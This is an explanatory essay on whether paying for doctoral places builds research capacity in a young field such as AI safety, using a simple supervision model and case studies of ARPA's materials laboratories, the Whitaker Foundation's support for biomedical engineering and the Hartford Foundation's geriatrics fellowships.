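# Does funding doctoral places build research capacity in a young field like AI safety?

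## How paying for doctorates is supposed to build a research field

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. In alignment research, the best-known part of the field, researchers try to make such systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Others test models for dangerous abilities, study what goes on inside them, or work out how to monitor systems that nobody fully trusts. AI safety researchers work in AI companies, universities, non-profit institutes and government bodies. Most newcomers now enter the field through mentored programmes that last a few months.

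Governments and foundations that wanted to enlarge other young fields often took a slower route and paid for PhDs. They hoped to build research capacity, which is a field's lasting ability to produce good research. That capacity depends on the field's people, supervisors, permanent posts, equipment and standards.

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Luke Muehlhauser (2017) examined how philanthropists had built up young fields, choosing cases partly for their resemblance to AI risk research in 2016. He concluded that the obvious methods, including fellowships and professorships, often work. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other fields quickly. But the bioethics case can't isolate the effect of training money, because foundations funded institutes, a visiting scholars' programme and a library together, while medical scandals were creating a demand for ethicists.

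### Who pays for a PhD, and who chooses

A PhD is an apprenticeship in research. The student spends several years on a problem under a supervisor, an experienced researcher who helps choose the problem and criticises the work. *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, the yearly count from the US National Science Foundation's statistics office (NCSES), includes only degrees that require a dissertation or an equivalent project and prepare students to make original contributions.

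Few science students pay for their own doctorates. Most hold a doctoral place, a funded position for one PhD student that usually covers fees and pays a living stipend for three to five years. Some are paid to teach, which was the main source of support for about a fifth of people who received US doctorates in 2024, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*. Most other support takes one of three forms.

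A fellowship is money that a funder awards to a student or early-career researcher, who can often choose where to take it. The student picks the topic, provided a supervisor agrees to take it on. The best-studied example is the US National Science Foundation (NSF) Graduate Research Fellowship Program, which dates from 1952. NSF receives nearly 14,000 applications a year and makes about 2,000 awards, each worth $159,000 over three years, including tuition (Georgia Tech, 2025).

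A training grant goes to a university, which runs a programme and chooses the students. A research assistantship is paid from a professor's research grant. The professor hires a student to help with the project, and so chooses the student and, within the terms of the grant, the topic.

A new field has few professors with grants and therefore few assistantships, which is one reason for a funder to prefer fellowships. *Reinventing postgraduate training in the plant sciences* gives another reason, which is that students with their own money can follow their interests instead of working on whatever a laboratory has funds for, and can choose better mentors.

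There is evidence on the other side. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari (2016), in *Training the scientific workforce*, studied US biomedical departments and found that extra fellowships and training-grant places raised total enrolment, but that graduates supported mainly by assistantships were more likely to take research jobs. *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients* puts their advantage over students on fellowships at 4.6 to 11 percentage points. It suggests that professors have more reason to train assistants well than students with outside funding, because their own output depends on the assistants' work. Part of the gap may reflect differences between the students who receive each kind of support. If the rest is real, fellowships bring more people into a field, but a smaller share of them stay in research.

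### From money to capacity

The number of doctoral students a field can add is limited by its supervision capacity, which is the number of students its experienced researchers can train well at one time. A funder can create fifty places in a year, but it can't produce the supervisors for them that quickly. If it funds more places than the field can supervise, places stay empty, weaker entrants fill them, or students are neglected.

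The students should also be people who would not otherwise have entered the field. Additionality is the share of funded people or work that the field would not have had without the funding. A fellowship for someone already set on alignment research, with an assistantship waiting, adds nobody directly, though it may free the assistantship for another student and so add a researcher indirectly. The corresponding failure is crowding out, when new researchers or money displace others instead of adding to the total.

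*Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem*, which covers nearly all US science and engineering PhD graduates since 1950, gives evidence that each extra government-funded trainee raises the number of doctorates by roughly one. That is a national total, however, and money aimed at one small field might still go to students whose supervisors use the field's terms in applications without doing research in it.

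The students then have to finish their doctorates, and some will leave early for a job or because their supervisor had no time for them. Those who finish also have to stay in the field. Retention is the share of funded graduates still doing research in the target field some years later. It depends heavily on absorption, the ability of employers and grant-givers to provide research posts in the field for new graduates. A graduate who leaves for ordinary software work may do very well but no longer adds to the field's research capacity.

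Some of the graduates who stay must become supervisors, or the number of students the field can train won't grow. The number of academic posts limits how many can. The simulation in *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering* treats openings for professors as the sum of departures and the new positions universities create, so more graduates do not lead to more openings.

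These shares multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foundation pays for 100 places and students fill 90. Half of those students would have entered the field anyway, which leaves 45. If 80% of them finish, 36 graduate. If half of the graduates stay in the field, 18 remain, and if a quarter of those go on to supervise, the foundation has added four or five supervisors.

### A simple model

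The yearly flow through a whole field follows from one line of arithmetic:

Graduates a year = supervisors × students per supervisor × completion rate ÷ years per doctorate

A hypothetical field of 50 supervisors with 4 students each would produce 50 × 4 × 0.8 ÷ 5 = 32 graduates a year if a doctorate takes 5 years and 80% of students complete it. (This assumes that students who drop out occupy their places for the full five years, so it slightly underestimates the number of graduates.) If half the graduates stay in the field and a quarter of those become supervisors, the field gains 4 supervisors a year. If 5% of supervisors leave or retire each year, it loses 2.5. The net gain is 1.5 supervisors, or 3%, a year, and at that rate the number of supervisors would double in about 23 years.

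| Case | Places | Graduates a year | Stay in the field | New supervisors | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 32 | 16 | 4 | +1.5 |
| Places double | 400 | 64 | 32 | 8 | +5.5 |
| Retention doubles | 200 | 32 | 32 | 8 | +5.5 |
| Supervision worsens (60% complete, in 6 years) | 200 | 20 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Places double and supervision worsens | 400 | 40 | 20 | 5 | +2.5 |
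| The same, and only 15% of those who stay can supervise | 400 | 40 | 20 | 3 | +0.5 |

Doubling the number of places and doubling retention have the same effect on the number of supervisors, but only the extra places need 200 more stipends. Retention can at most double, from 50% to 100%. Extra places produce no graduates for the first five years, and those graduates take longer still to become supervisors.

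The last row should worry a funder, because doubling the places gives each supervisor eight students. If that weakens training enough that fewer students finish, degrees take longer and fewer graduates are able to train others, the field grows more slowly than it did before the funding.

The model also tacitly assumes that there are enough posts for a quarter of graduates to become supervisors. In *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024) used a measure from epidemiology to show how scarce posts are. They divided each year's PhD graduates by the number of professors and multiplied by a 20-year career to get the number of PhD graduates an average professor produces in a working life. For US engineering from 2006 to 2021, this was 8.1. If the number of posts stays constant, about one graduate in eight can expect a tenure-track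 job, the kind that leads to a permanent professorship. The odds in computer science were much the same.

By that formula, the invented field produces 12.8 PhDs per supervisor. If the number of supervisor posts stayed constant, there would be room for only 2.5 of each year's 32 graduates. In the model, 4 get posts because somebody creates 1.5 new ones every year. If the doctoral places doubled, somebody would have to create 5.5 a year. Otherwise the field would produce twice as many graduates but no additional supervisors. AI safety is somewhat less constrained because companies and institutes also employ researchers who can mentor, though these employers usually cannot award the degree.

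### Paying for research or for researchers

If funders pay for more research without paying to train more researchers, the extra money may only raise wages. The economist Paul Romer made this argument in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2001). He began from the identity E = N × w, where E is spending on research, N is the number of researchers and w is their average wage. If N cannot change, any increase in E raises w. Suppose a field has 100 qualified people earning $200,000 each, and its funders raise the budget from $20 million to $30 million. Employers bid against each other until the same 100 people earn $300,000 each and do the same amount of research.

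Romer's main evidence came from *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998). During the American defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending as a share of national income rose by 11%. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. He calculated that estimates that ignore the wage effect may overstate the effectiveness of research spending by 30 to 50%. Firms that receive no government money must also pay the higher wages, so the spending crowds out some private research.

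The supply of scientists and engineers responds slowly partly because training takes years, but Romer put much of the blame on universities. He had an assistant request information from 60 leading science and engineering departments. None supplied figures on graduates' salaries, whereas seven of ten business schools included them in the first packet they sent. Students can't respond to wages they don't know about. Despite the computer boom, the number of US bachelor's degrees in engineering was no higher in 1995 than in 1981.

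Romer's remedy was to subsidise supply. Among other measures, he proposed fellowships of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study, which students could use in any field of natural science or engineering and at any institution. About 50,000 students would hold one at any time, at a cost of about $1 billion a year. He expected universities to design new courses to attract these students, and wrote that if no new courses appeared, the government should presumably drop the scheme.

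The argument fits tax credits for companies better than it fits university grants, because professors spend part of their grants on students. Romer himself attributed the rise in US science and engineering doctorates, from about 12,500 a year in the mid-1980s to 19,000 in 1995, to growing support for university research. *Federal Research Funding and STEM Education* (Cook, Ghose and Khmelnitskaya, 2026) compared colleges, fields and years from 1971 to 2016 and found that federal research grants generate 27.4% of the science and engineering doctorates at 200 US research universities. Research money that goes to companies, or to institutes without students, is closer to the case Romer described.

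The opposite worry is that training researchers is wasteful if there are no jobs for them, as American physicists discovered when their job market collapsed around 1970. By Romer's own figures, US universities in the early 1980s employed about 17,000 people who had earned science or engineering PhDs within the previous three years, half of them in faculty jobs. By 1995 the total had reached 23,000, but still only about 8,500 had faculty jobs. Romer proposed training people for industry instead of for professorships. Hill's *Leave science careers to the market?* summarises a *Nature* article in which the journalist Colin Macilwain took a harder line, arguing that government promotion of science careers inflates supply and lets employers pay scientists less. He was writing about schemes in schools, but the same argument applies to doctorates.

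Others doubt that a surplus does much harm compared with a shortage. The economist Donna Ginther told Undark (2025) that training fewer scientists could devastate research, since discoveries now take a decade or two to reach the market. Both sides can be right about the same field at different times, because a doctorate takes long enough that a shortage can become a glut before the first funded students graduate.

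### Judging whether a programme worked

Four outcomes matter for a programme meant to build research capacity: output, retention, supervision and quality. Output is the amount of research the field produces, and retention is whether graduates stay in the field. Supervision covers both the attention students received and whether graduates went on to train others. Quality, the hardest to measure, is whether the work and the people doing it remained as good as their numbers grew. NCSES regards yearly counts of doctorates as possible leading indicators of a country's capacity to create knowledge. These counts are easy to collect, but they don't cover what happens after graduation.

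Funders usually report how well their award winners have done. This can overstate the effect of the money, because a committee chose those people because they were likely to do well. Suppose the best 100 of 1,000 applicants receive fellowships, and 90% of them finish their doctorates, compared with 70% of the rest. If 88% of the winners would have finished anyway, the fellowship accounts for only two points of the 20-point gap, and the committee's selection of stronger applicants accounts for the other 18.

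A better comparison is between winners and applicants who nearly won. NSF gives some unsuccessful applicants an honourable mention, and NORC surveyed them alongside the fellows for its *Evaluation of the NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship Program* (2014). *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021) compared 3,678 winners and honourable mentions and found that the award raised the chance of completing the degree and of moving on to postdoctoral or academic work. Reviewers still preferred the winners, so the comparison probably retains some bias.

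*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* compares applicants just above and just below the funding cut-off at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. A postdoctoral fellowship there led to about one extra publication over five years, a rise of about 20%. In *Funding for the Future*, Graddy-Reed and Lanahan (2018) describe the effect of federal funding on the research output of life sciences graduate students as relatively small, and near zero for women.

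Even a perfect comparison of winners and runners-up measures only how an award affects people already on their way into the field, because most runners-up for an elite fellowship probably do a PhD anyway with other funding. To learn how many researchers a field would have had without the programme, an evaluator has to compare universities, fields or years with more and less funding, or offer funding at random. Romer wanted the government to test his portable fellowships with a random experiment. It would take the 100,000 or more American pupils who pass an advanced calculus exam each year and promise fellowships to a random group of them. The others might get a new computer, which he suggested for fairness. The government would then track how many in each group went on to science degrees.

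## Materials science: the Pentagon's university laboratories, 1960 to 1972

In July 1960 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), part of the US Defense Department, signed contracts for Interdisciplinary Laboratories at Cornell, Northwestern and the University of Pennsylvania. Nine more universities had joined by 1962. Their professors and doctoral students studied metals, ceramics, plastics, semiconductors and other engineering materials. *Materials and Man's Needs*, the National Academies' survey of the field in the early 1970s, found that virtually no American degree programme had "materials" in its title in 1960. DARPA's *Materials Science* credits the agency with helping to establish the field. Detor (2025), in *DARPA's Breakthrough R&D in Materials and Manufacturing*, puts the laboratories under the heading "Founding of the Materials Science Field".

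### A shortage of people and of places to train them

In the 1950s, many technologists thought materials were holding back military, space and nuclear projects more than anything else, according to a history of ARPA quoted in Defense Media Network's *The Stuff of National Security* (2018). A missile's nose cone had to survive the heat of re-entry, and metals in nuclear reactors grew brittle under radiation.

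No single university department trained people for all of this work. Metallurgists studied metals, often alongside mining engineers. A few departments taught ceramics, and chemists taught polymers (the long-chain molecules in plastics and rubber), if anyone did. In March 1958 the staff of President Eisenhower's science advisers complained that too few people had a good grounding in solid-state physics (the physics of crystals and other solids), physical chemistry and crystallography. Their paper, reprinted by Baker in *Advances in Materials Research and Development* (1987), recommended funding universities because the money would produce trained people as well as research.

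The mathematician John von Neumann had reached the same view earlier, as an adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission. Robert Sproull, one of the programme's promoters, recounts in a companion chapter that von Neumann asked what limited materials science and was told it was a lack of people. When he asked why nobody trained more, he was told that universities lacked the facilities.

Four universities proposed materials institutes early in 1956, but officials doubted whether the federal government should get involved in education or put up buildings on campuses, according to the National Academies' *History of the Development of Interdisciplinary Materials Research Centers*. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revived the idea. A panel then proposed a single national laboratory. Nearly everyone opposed it, mostly because it would reassign people already in the field without adding new ones,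 and the plan was dropped.

### What the contracts paid for

The Atomic Energy Commission could sign contracts for only one year at a time, which was too short for a university that had to borrow money for a building or appoint professors on the tenure track. The Defense Department could make longer commitments, so its agency ARPA funded the laboratories instead. ARPA signed four-year contracts and extended them by a year annually, so a laboratory always had at least three years of funding ahead. ARPA also repaid universities for new buildings, usually over ten years.

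The laboratories bought expensive instruments, such as electron microscopes, and hired technicians to run them for all the researchers. ARPA gave each laboratory a block grant, a lump sum that a local director and a committee of professors divided up. They could spend it on new faculty, equipment or support for a professor who wanted to change fields. ARPA asked for little more than research into the properties of materials.

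Students stayed in the existing departments, so someone working on semiconductors might earn a doctorate in physics while sharing a microscope with metallurgists. ARPA's money worked partly like a training grant, since the university decided how to use it, and partly like a professor's research grant. In 1970, 57% of full-time graduate students in metallurgy and materials were research assistants, and only about a fifth held fellowships or traineeships. The share who were research assistants was the highest in any field, compared with 30% in engineering as a whole.

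ARPA funded 3 of the 45 proposals it received in the first round. It wanted universities that could expand, but it gave contracts only to those that already had strong departments. The unsuccessful applicants shared $6 million in equipment grants.

### Students and supervisors in 1969

The programme was at its largest in 1969. Detor's figures for that year are $18.7 million, 600 faculty members, 2,400 graduate students and 360 PhDs. In an earlier history published alongside Baker's chapter, Lyle Schwartz gives $18.97 million, including $1.8 million for buildings, with nearly 600 faculty, 2,385 students and the same 360 PhDs. The National Research Council's *The National Science Foundation's Materials Research Science and Engineering Centers Program* (2007) has the same figures for people and degrees.

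That is about four students per faculty member, as in the previous section's invented field, and 0.6 doctorates per faculty member a year. Under that field's assumptions, 600 supervisors would produce 384 graduates a year, close to the actual 360.

ARPA can't take credit for all 360, however. Schwartz estimates that the laboratories produced about 3,000 PhDs between 1960 and 1985, or about 120 a year, mainly on block grants. The 1969 count appears to include everyone who took part, whoever paid for them. According to the National Academies' survey, the country's materials centres and their associated professors received about $51 million for research in 1971, only about a third of it as block grants. The rest went directly to individual professors, many of whom would presumably have had students without ARPA.

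Most of the graduates were not materials scientists by title. When the National Science Foundation (NSF) took over the laboratories, 35% of the faculty were physicists, 25% were chemists, and only 19% belonged to departments of metallurgy or materials. All US materials and metallurgy departments together awarded about 270 PhDs a year in 1967–71, fewer than the laboratories reported for 1969.

Between 1964 and 1970, the faculty in American metallurgy and materials programmes grew from 522 to 758 and their graduate students from 1,583 to 2,222, so each professor had about three students throughout. ARPA paid for some of the professors as well as students, although these national totals include many departments it never funded. A funder that pays only for doctoral places cannot be sure that the number of supervisors will grow with the number of students.

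Industry was the main first employer of people who took advanced degrees in 1971. The survey didn't follow them beyond their first jobs, so their retention is unknown. They also entered a worse job market than their professors had. Federal spending on materials research, adjusted for inflation, peaked in 1966 and had fallen by about 15% by 1971, while the number of new graduates reached a record. The National Academies named this combination as one of the main reasons jobs were scarce.

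### The transfer to NSF and the MITRE evaluation

NSF took over the laboratories from ARPA in 1972 and renamed them Materials Research Laboratories. The National Research Council attributes the transfer to the Mansfield Amendment, through which Congress made the Defense Department give up research not directly related to its mission. NSF kept the block grants but demanded more collaboration, because under ARPA professors from different departments had shared buildings and instruments but written few papers together. The budget fell from $17.2 million in 1971 to $12.1 million in 1974, and the number of faculty fell to 532 by 1975 and 400 by 1985.

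Until then most of the praise had come from people with a stake in the programme. Two years after the first contracts, *The interdisciplinary laboratory program in materials sciences* (Yost and Vicars, 1962), written by ARPA managers, called it "revolutionary in character". Sproull thought the programme was a spectacular success but warned readers not to trust him, since "All education experiments are evaluated by their promoters." He suggested asking what the same money would have achieved as ordinary grants to individual professors.

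In 1976 NSF commissioned a study from the MITRE Corporation, which reported in 1978. MITRE examined 16 of the laboratories, including three that had closed or were closing, and compared them with the 15 universities that received the most money in ordinary project grants from NSF's materials division. It also included four laboratories funded by the Department of Energy and NASA. Reviewers judged a statistical sample of 690 papers, and MITRE counted citations to more than 2,000. A panel of 19 experts rated the major achievements that the laboratories put forward.

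Universities with NSF laboratories had better faculty and equipment for materials research than universities with no materials centre, and were about as well off as universities whose centres had other sponsors. The papers differed much less. Reviewers' ratings of how innovative and how interdisciplinary they were showed no statistically significant gap. Block-grant work scored higher than project-funded work for the quality of its procedures, but lower for its contribution per paper. It attracted about as many citations as work at universities without a materials centre. At the laboratories, papers from ordinary project grants attracted significantly more citations than papers from the block grants.

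The laboratories did best on major achievements, with much more than their share, relative to their NSF funding, of those the panel rated in the top 15%. They had slightly less than their share of the top 25%, which makes the first result look less secure. MITRE also credited them with high-risk work that nobody else was doing, and judged about 70% of their research to be unlike other NSF-funded work.

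Later writers drew different conclusions from this. Schwartz quoted the finding on major achievements and noted that only one cohort of students had passed through since NSF began to insist on teams. In *Data on U.S. Materials Research Laboratories* (1990), Rustum Roy and Tonia Devon concluded that block grants and ordinary grants had performed about equally, even though block grants saved professors a great deal of time writing proposals. They also cited a National Academies finding that papers and degrees per dollar varied tenfold between laboratories. With that much variation, the average is of little use for predicting what a new laboratory would achieve.

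The comparison universities were already among the best funded in the field, so MITRE's results are evidence about how to fund strong departments. They can't show what would have happened to a weak department, or how many people would have become materials researchers without the programme.

NSF replaced the laboratories with smaller centres from 1994, and in 2006 seven of ARPA's original twelve universities still had one. The number of students and postdoctoral researchers the new programme reported supporting grew from 326 to 1,309 over roughly its first decade, while its budget barely grew. Most of those students received only part of their support from a centre. The National Research Council estimated that the number of full-time places had fallen, and regarded spreading the money over more students as a dilution. NSF still funds such centres and expects the six it chose in July 2026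 to support more than 150 graduate students, according to Mary Scott Nabers' *Six university research centers receive $108M for advanced materials* (2026).

### Would materials science have grown anyway?

The number of master's degrees and doctorates from materials departments grew by 12 to 13% a year through the 1960s, enough to triple in a decade, but the number in engineering as a whole grew just as fast. Materials' share of engineering PhDs had been falling since the late 1950s. If ARPA had created the field, degrees in it should have grown faster than degrees in neighbouring subjects. The National Academies found no sign in these figures that the block grants had caused any special increase.

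This test is somewhat unfair to ARPA because it leaves out the physicists and chemists who made up most of the laboratories' faculty, and compares materials with fields that were also receiving large federal sums after Sputnik. Without the laboratories, materials might have fallen further behind. Still, the figures do not support the idea that ARPA's programme produced more graduates than general funding for engineering would have done.

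Much of the growth in materials departments came from renaming existing ones. Schwartz counts 11 departments with a "materials" title in 1964, 29 in 1970 and 51 in 1985. Between 1964 and 1985 the number of metallurgy departments fell from 31 to 17, and the total, including mining and mixed departments, rose only from 69 to 90. The National Academies found fewer than ten really new programmes by the early 1970s, most of them small.

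ARPA's funding doesn't predict very well which universities became strong in materials science. The National Academies found little or no correlation between the size of a university's block grants and its development as a "materials school". Their list of the ten strongest graduate programmes, based on numbers of faculty, students and doctorates, includes only four of the twelve universities with ARPA laboratories. It also includes Lehigh and Ohio State, which had no ARPA laboratory.

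Much of the science was under way before 1960. Solid-state physics had expanded quickly after the Second World War, and by 1953 students were packing the courses that Frederick Seitz and John Bardeen taught at Illinois. Industrial laboratories had produced the transistor and new polymers. Metallurgy departments had spent the 1940s and 1950s shifting their focus from smelting and ore towards how a solid's structure determines its properties. The White House staff noted in 1958 that several universities were already planning a joint science of materials but lacked buildings and equipment.

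Metallurgy and solid-state physics would probably have produced something like materials science without ARPA, though perhaps later and with weaker links between departments. Schwartz's best argument for the programme is that ceramics and even polymers had become a normal part of the curriculum at the universities with laboratories by the early 1970s. He concedes that other universities were moving the same way, but says the laboratories led the change.

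Nobody has separated the effect of the student places from that of the posts and equipment, because each university received all three together. A comparison with the universities that lost the first competition might have done so, because they got instruments through $6 million in equipment grants without the rest of the package, but MITRE chose its comparison universities by their project grants instead. Sproull attributed the laboratories' success mainly to facilities and continuity. He listed eight important features on the university side, including long contracts, central buildings, shared instruments, committed directors and strong existing departments, but not the number of student places.

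## Biomedical engineering and geriatrics: two foundations that set out to build a field

Two private American foundations tried to do for their chosen fields roughly what ARPA had done for materials science. The Whitaker Foundation chose biomedical engineering, which applies engineering to medicine and covers heart pumps, artificial joints, scanners and laboratory-grown tissue. The foundation opened in 1976 and closed in 2006 after spending its whole endowment. In 1982 the John A. Hartford Foundation turned to geriatrics, the medical care of older people, and to the related nursing and social work. Both paid for doctoral students as only one part of a larger programme, and Whitaker supported far more professors with research grants than students with fellowships.

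### Why Whitaker paid mainly for professors

Uncas Whitaker, an engineer and lawyer, made his fortune from electrical connectors. His foundation adopted biomedical engineering, a field that had trouble getting grants. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed into Existence* reports that in the 1960s and 1970s NIH regularly rejected medical proposals that involved a lot of engineering, which it regarded as NSF's business, while NSF thought that engineering proposals with a large medical component belonged at NIH.

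That account is admiring and cites the foundation's own history, but grant recipients described a similar problem. In *A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell* (Bloom, 2005), Peter Ma, who worked on scaffolds for growing cartilage, said he had not been ready to compete for NIH money when Whitaker funded him. Darrell Irvine, who received one of the last grants in 2003, thought NIH would have been extremely unlikely to back someone with so few results.

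By the time it closed, the foundation had awarded $805 million, over $710 million of it in biomedical engineering. Nearly 1,500 faculty members had received research grants to help them start academic careers, and just over 400 graduate students had held fellowships. Universities had used its grants to help put up 13 buildings. The number of biomedical engineering departments had almost tripled in ten years, to about 75. (Other counts differ. Philanthropy Roundtable has 22 departments in the early 1990s and 80 later, while Bloom wrote only of a doubling.)

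Awards to whole departments could be much larger than research grants to individuals. Boston University received $14 million in 2001 and spent it over five years on an expansion that ended with new shared facilities, according to BU Today's *A milestone for biomedical engineering*. The final 44 individual grants totaled just over $10 million, or about $230,000 each, according to Anderson's *Whitaker F'dn awards to end*.

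In the first round of student fellowships, 122 people applied for up to 30 places, as Veggeberg reported in *Bioengineering Grad Students To Begin Receiving Whitaker Foundation Support*. Peter Katona, then a vice president of the foundation, said it would award fewer than 30 if too few applicants were good enough. The foundation planned to fund up to 150 students at a time once the scheme was fully running.

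*BME education after Whitaker*, a slide presentation from the foundation's last years, lists the likely effects of ending each kind of grant. The entry for fellowships is "excellent students will get other support". The entry for awards to departments is that growth would moderate, with a bracketed question about whether that might be good. The research grants are the only ones for which the slides predict that Whitaker would be missed. Katona, who had become president, gave the same answer in 2006, when he said the field would miss the grants for new faculty most. The foundation itself therefore thought its fellowships had low additionality, at least for the strong students it was choosing.

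The planned closure was probably another reason. In 1991 the foundation's committee decided to close the foundation in 2006, and it raised spending to about $70 million a year. A university that has opened a department and tenured its professors usually has to keep paying for them after the funder leaves, whereas a fellowship scheme ends.

Whitaker's research grants may also have added more PhD graduates each year than its fellowships could. By Roy and colleagues' formula, the average US professor of biomedical engineering produced PhD graduates at a rate of 12.1 per 20-year career between 2006 and 2021, or about 0.6 a year. If all 1,500 of Whitaker's grant holders supervised at that rate, they would produce 900 graduates a year. Many of them would have had the same careers without Whitaker, and some surely left. But if the foundation was responsible for even a tenth of those careers, it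 added about 90 graduates a year, compared with at most 30 new fellows a year under the original plan. Somebody else had to pay for the extra students, and a research grant probably cost more than a fellowship, so the grants' advantage per dollar is smaller than their advantage in number of graduates.

### Biomedical engineering after the foundation closed

The number of doctorates in biomedical engineering grew much faster than in the rest of engineering, and it grew fastest around the time of the closure. The counts below are from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate*.

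| Year | Biomedical engineering doctorates | All engineering doctorates | Biomedical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 173 | 5,820 | 3.0% |
| 1999 | 245 | 5,330 | 4.6% |
| 2004 | 369 | 5,776 | 6.4% |
| 2009 | 834 | 7,642 | 10.9% |
| 2014 | 1,046 | 9,626 | 10.9% |
| 2019 | 1,163 | 10,298 | 11.3% |
| 2024 | 1,282 | 11,169 | 11.5% |

Materials science departments grew only as fast as engineering as a whole in the 1960s, whereas biomedical engineering more than tripled its share in 15 years. Most people who graduated in 2009 would have started around 2003 or 2004, when many of the departments were new and Whitaker was still spending over $60 million a year. The share has barely changed since 2009, so the field kept its gains without the foundation but stopped growing faster than engineering as a whole.

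Some of the growth may be relabelling. A student who would once have earned a mechanical engineering doctorate for work on hip joints might now earn a biomedical one. But relabelling can't explain all of the growth, because doctorates in mechanical, chemical and electrical engineering also rose between 2004 and 2009.

Whitaker's money is harder to separate from the government's. In December 2000 President Clinton signed a law creating the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering (NIBIB) within NIH. The institute's first budget, for 2002, was $112 million, according to NIBIB, and its 2004 appropriation was $288.9 million, about four times what Whitaker spent in a year. Some of this money was not new, since a working group spent 2002 deciding which existing grants to transfer to the institute, and NIH's total budget was growing fast in those years anyway.

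Bloom credits the foundation with drawing so much attention to the field that other funders joined in. If that is right, Whitaker is partly responsible for the federal money. Philanthropy Roundtable overstates the foundation's role when it writes that Whitaker "essentially invented" the discipline, since the University of Pennsylvania had started a programme in the 1920s and several other universities had followed by the 1970s. In its own presentation, the foundation answered the question of whether the field depended on Whitaker with "NO!!" and listed itself fourth among the reasons for the field's growth, after new technology, better understanding of biology and students' interest.

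None of these figures comes with a comparison group, although universities that narrowly missed Whitaker's department awards could have served as one.

The prediction about students seems to have come true, as good students could still find fellowships. *PhD Student Funding Patterns* used 103,373 responses to the national survey of new engineering and computing doctorates from 2007 to 2016, nearly all from after the closure. It found that a larger share of students relied mainly on fellowships in biomedical and biological engineering than in any other branch of engineering. Their funding looked more like that of biologists, so the high share may reflect NIH's funding practices more than Whitaker's example.

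An analysis listed with *PhD Student Funding Patterns* in NSF's public archive covers 2015–2019 graduates whose jobs were known. It found that 52% of those in biomedical and related engineering went to universities, medical schools or research institutions, compared with 33% across engineering and computer science. Yet Roy and colleagues' formula implies that 91 to 92% of biomedical engineering PhDs would not get a tenure-track post in their own field. Both figures can be true if many of the graduates at universities were in temporary research posts.

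Whitaker helped to create hundreds of faculty careers, but the number of biomedical engineering graduates per professor still ended up well above the engineering average of 8.1 (in metallurgy and materials it was 15.4). Professors take on students to get research done, and the number of students depends on the grants available as well as the number of permanent jobs. Industry absorbed some of the extra graduates: the share of biomedical graduates going there rose from 25% in 2010–2014 to 33% in 2015–2019, while the share going to universities and research institutions fell from 59% to 52%.

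Biomedical engineering now depends on federal grants as it once depended on the Whitaker Foundation. After the research cuts of 2025, the head of a 35-person centre at Northwestern University told The Bent (2025), an engineering society's magazine, that his donors could not pay for all the centre's research programmes. Tejal Desai, the dean of engineering at Brown, expected to take fewer risks. A foundation can close safely if another funder has taken over, but the field then depends on that funder's decisions.

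### Hartford's doctoral fellows

By the early 1980s American geriatrics had journals, textbooks and professional societies, but few specialists relative to the number of people who would soon be old. The Hartford Foundation had much less money than NIH, so it tried to train people who would train others. Its former chair Norman Volk explained in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Norman Volk, April 1, 2016* (2016) that the foundation called this plan a "three-legged stool", with programmes for doctors, nurses and social workers.

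For doctors, the foundation set up centres at leading medical schools that could mentor junior faculty. It also helped to fund the Beeson awards, which went to ten researchers each year and gave them $150,000 annually for three years. The nursing centres supported doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Hartford chose nursing schools partly because they already had geriatric nurses on the faculty who could act as mentors and could raise matching money from their universities. By 2012 it had made 560 grants in geriatrics worth $451 million, according to Muehlhauser.

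The clearest evidence on doctoral funding comes from social work. Hartford began with the Faculty Scholars, a scheme of money and career support for junior professors who worked on ageing. It then decided that it also needed to reach people earlier, and in 2000 it gave $2.4 million to the Gerontological Society of America to start the Doctoral Fellows programme. (Gerontology is the study of ageing.)

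Fellows were already doctoral students, and each received a $50,000 dissertation grant over two years so that they could stop working part-time and finish their research. The programme also brought them together, introduced them to leading people in the field and taught them leadership. The John A. Hartford Foundation gave three reasons for the design: doctorates were expensive, social work students had little access to outside grants, and universities often neglected mentoring.

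The John A. Hartford Foundation's *Celebrating Thirty Years of Aging and Health* (2012) reports that 96% of 104 Doctoral Fellows completed their dissertations, compared with 71% of doctoral candidates outside the programme. As of 2010, 47% of the fellows held tenure-track posts, compared with 27% of rejected applicants. An earlier evaluation found that 59% of fellows in the first six groups and 34% of a comparison group held such posts. Both rates were probably higher because the people in that evaluation had had longer to find jobs.

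The comparison with rejected applicants still overstates the programme's effect, because the selectors were looking for future professors. If the fellowship caused the whole gap of twenty percentage points, it added about 21 tenure-track professors among 104 people. That is the most this comparison can support, but it would be a real gain for a small branch of social work, since each professor could teach and supervise for decades.

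The 47% covers fellows who had tenure-track posts, which is not quite the same as retention in the field. Some of them may have moved away from ageing, and fellows outside the 47% may have studied it in research institutes or government.

The Faculty Scholars had better reported results. All 125 remained in geriatric social work faculty posts, 96% of those eligible for tenure were promoted, and more than a tenth became deans, associate deans or heads of programmes. They had brought in over $75 million in further research money and taught more than 7,300 students. But they already had academic jobs and had already chosen to work on ageing, and the foundation reported no comparison group. People are more likely to leave the field earlier, between the dissertation and the first permanent post. This is a reason to support students through that stage, even though a scheme for established faculty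 will nearly always report higher retention.

From 2005 to 2009 Hartford also supported students at an earlier stage, paying for up to 80 in the second or third year of a doctorate to attend special sessions at scientific meetings, where they met senior researchers and practised writing proposals. Its partner in that scheme, the Association for Gerontology Education in Social Work, also ran a Pre-Dissertation Fellows Program. *Turning Doctoral Students into Faculty in Gerontological Social Work* (Kusmaul, Wladkowski and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of people who took part in that program between 2010 and 2016.

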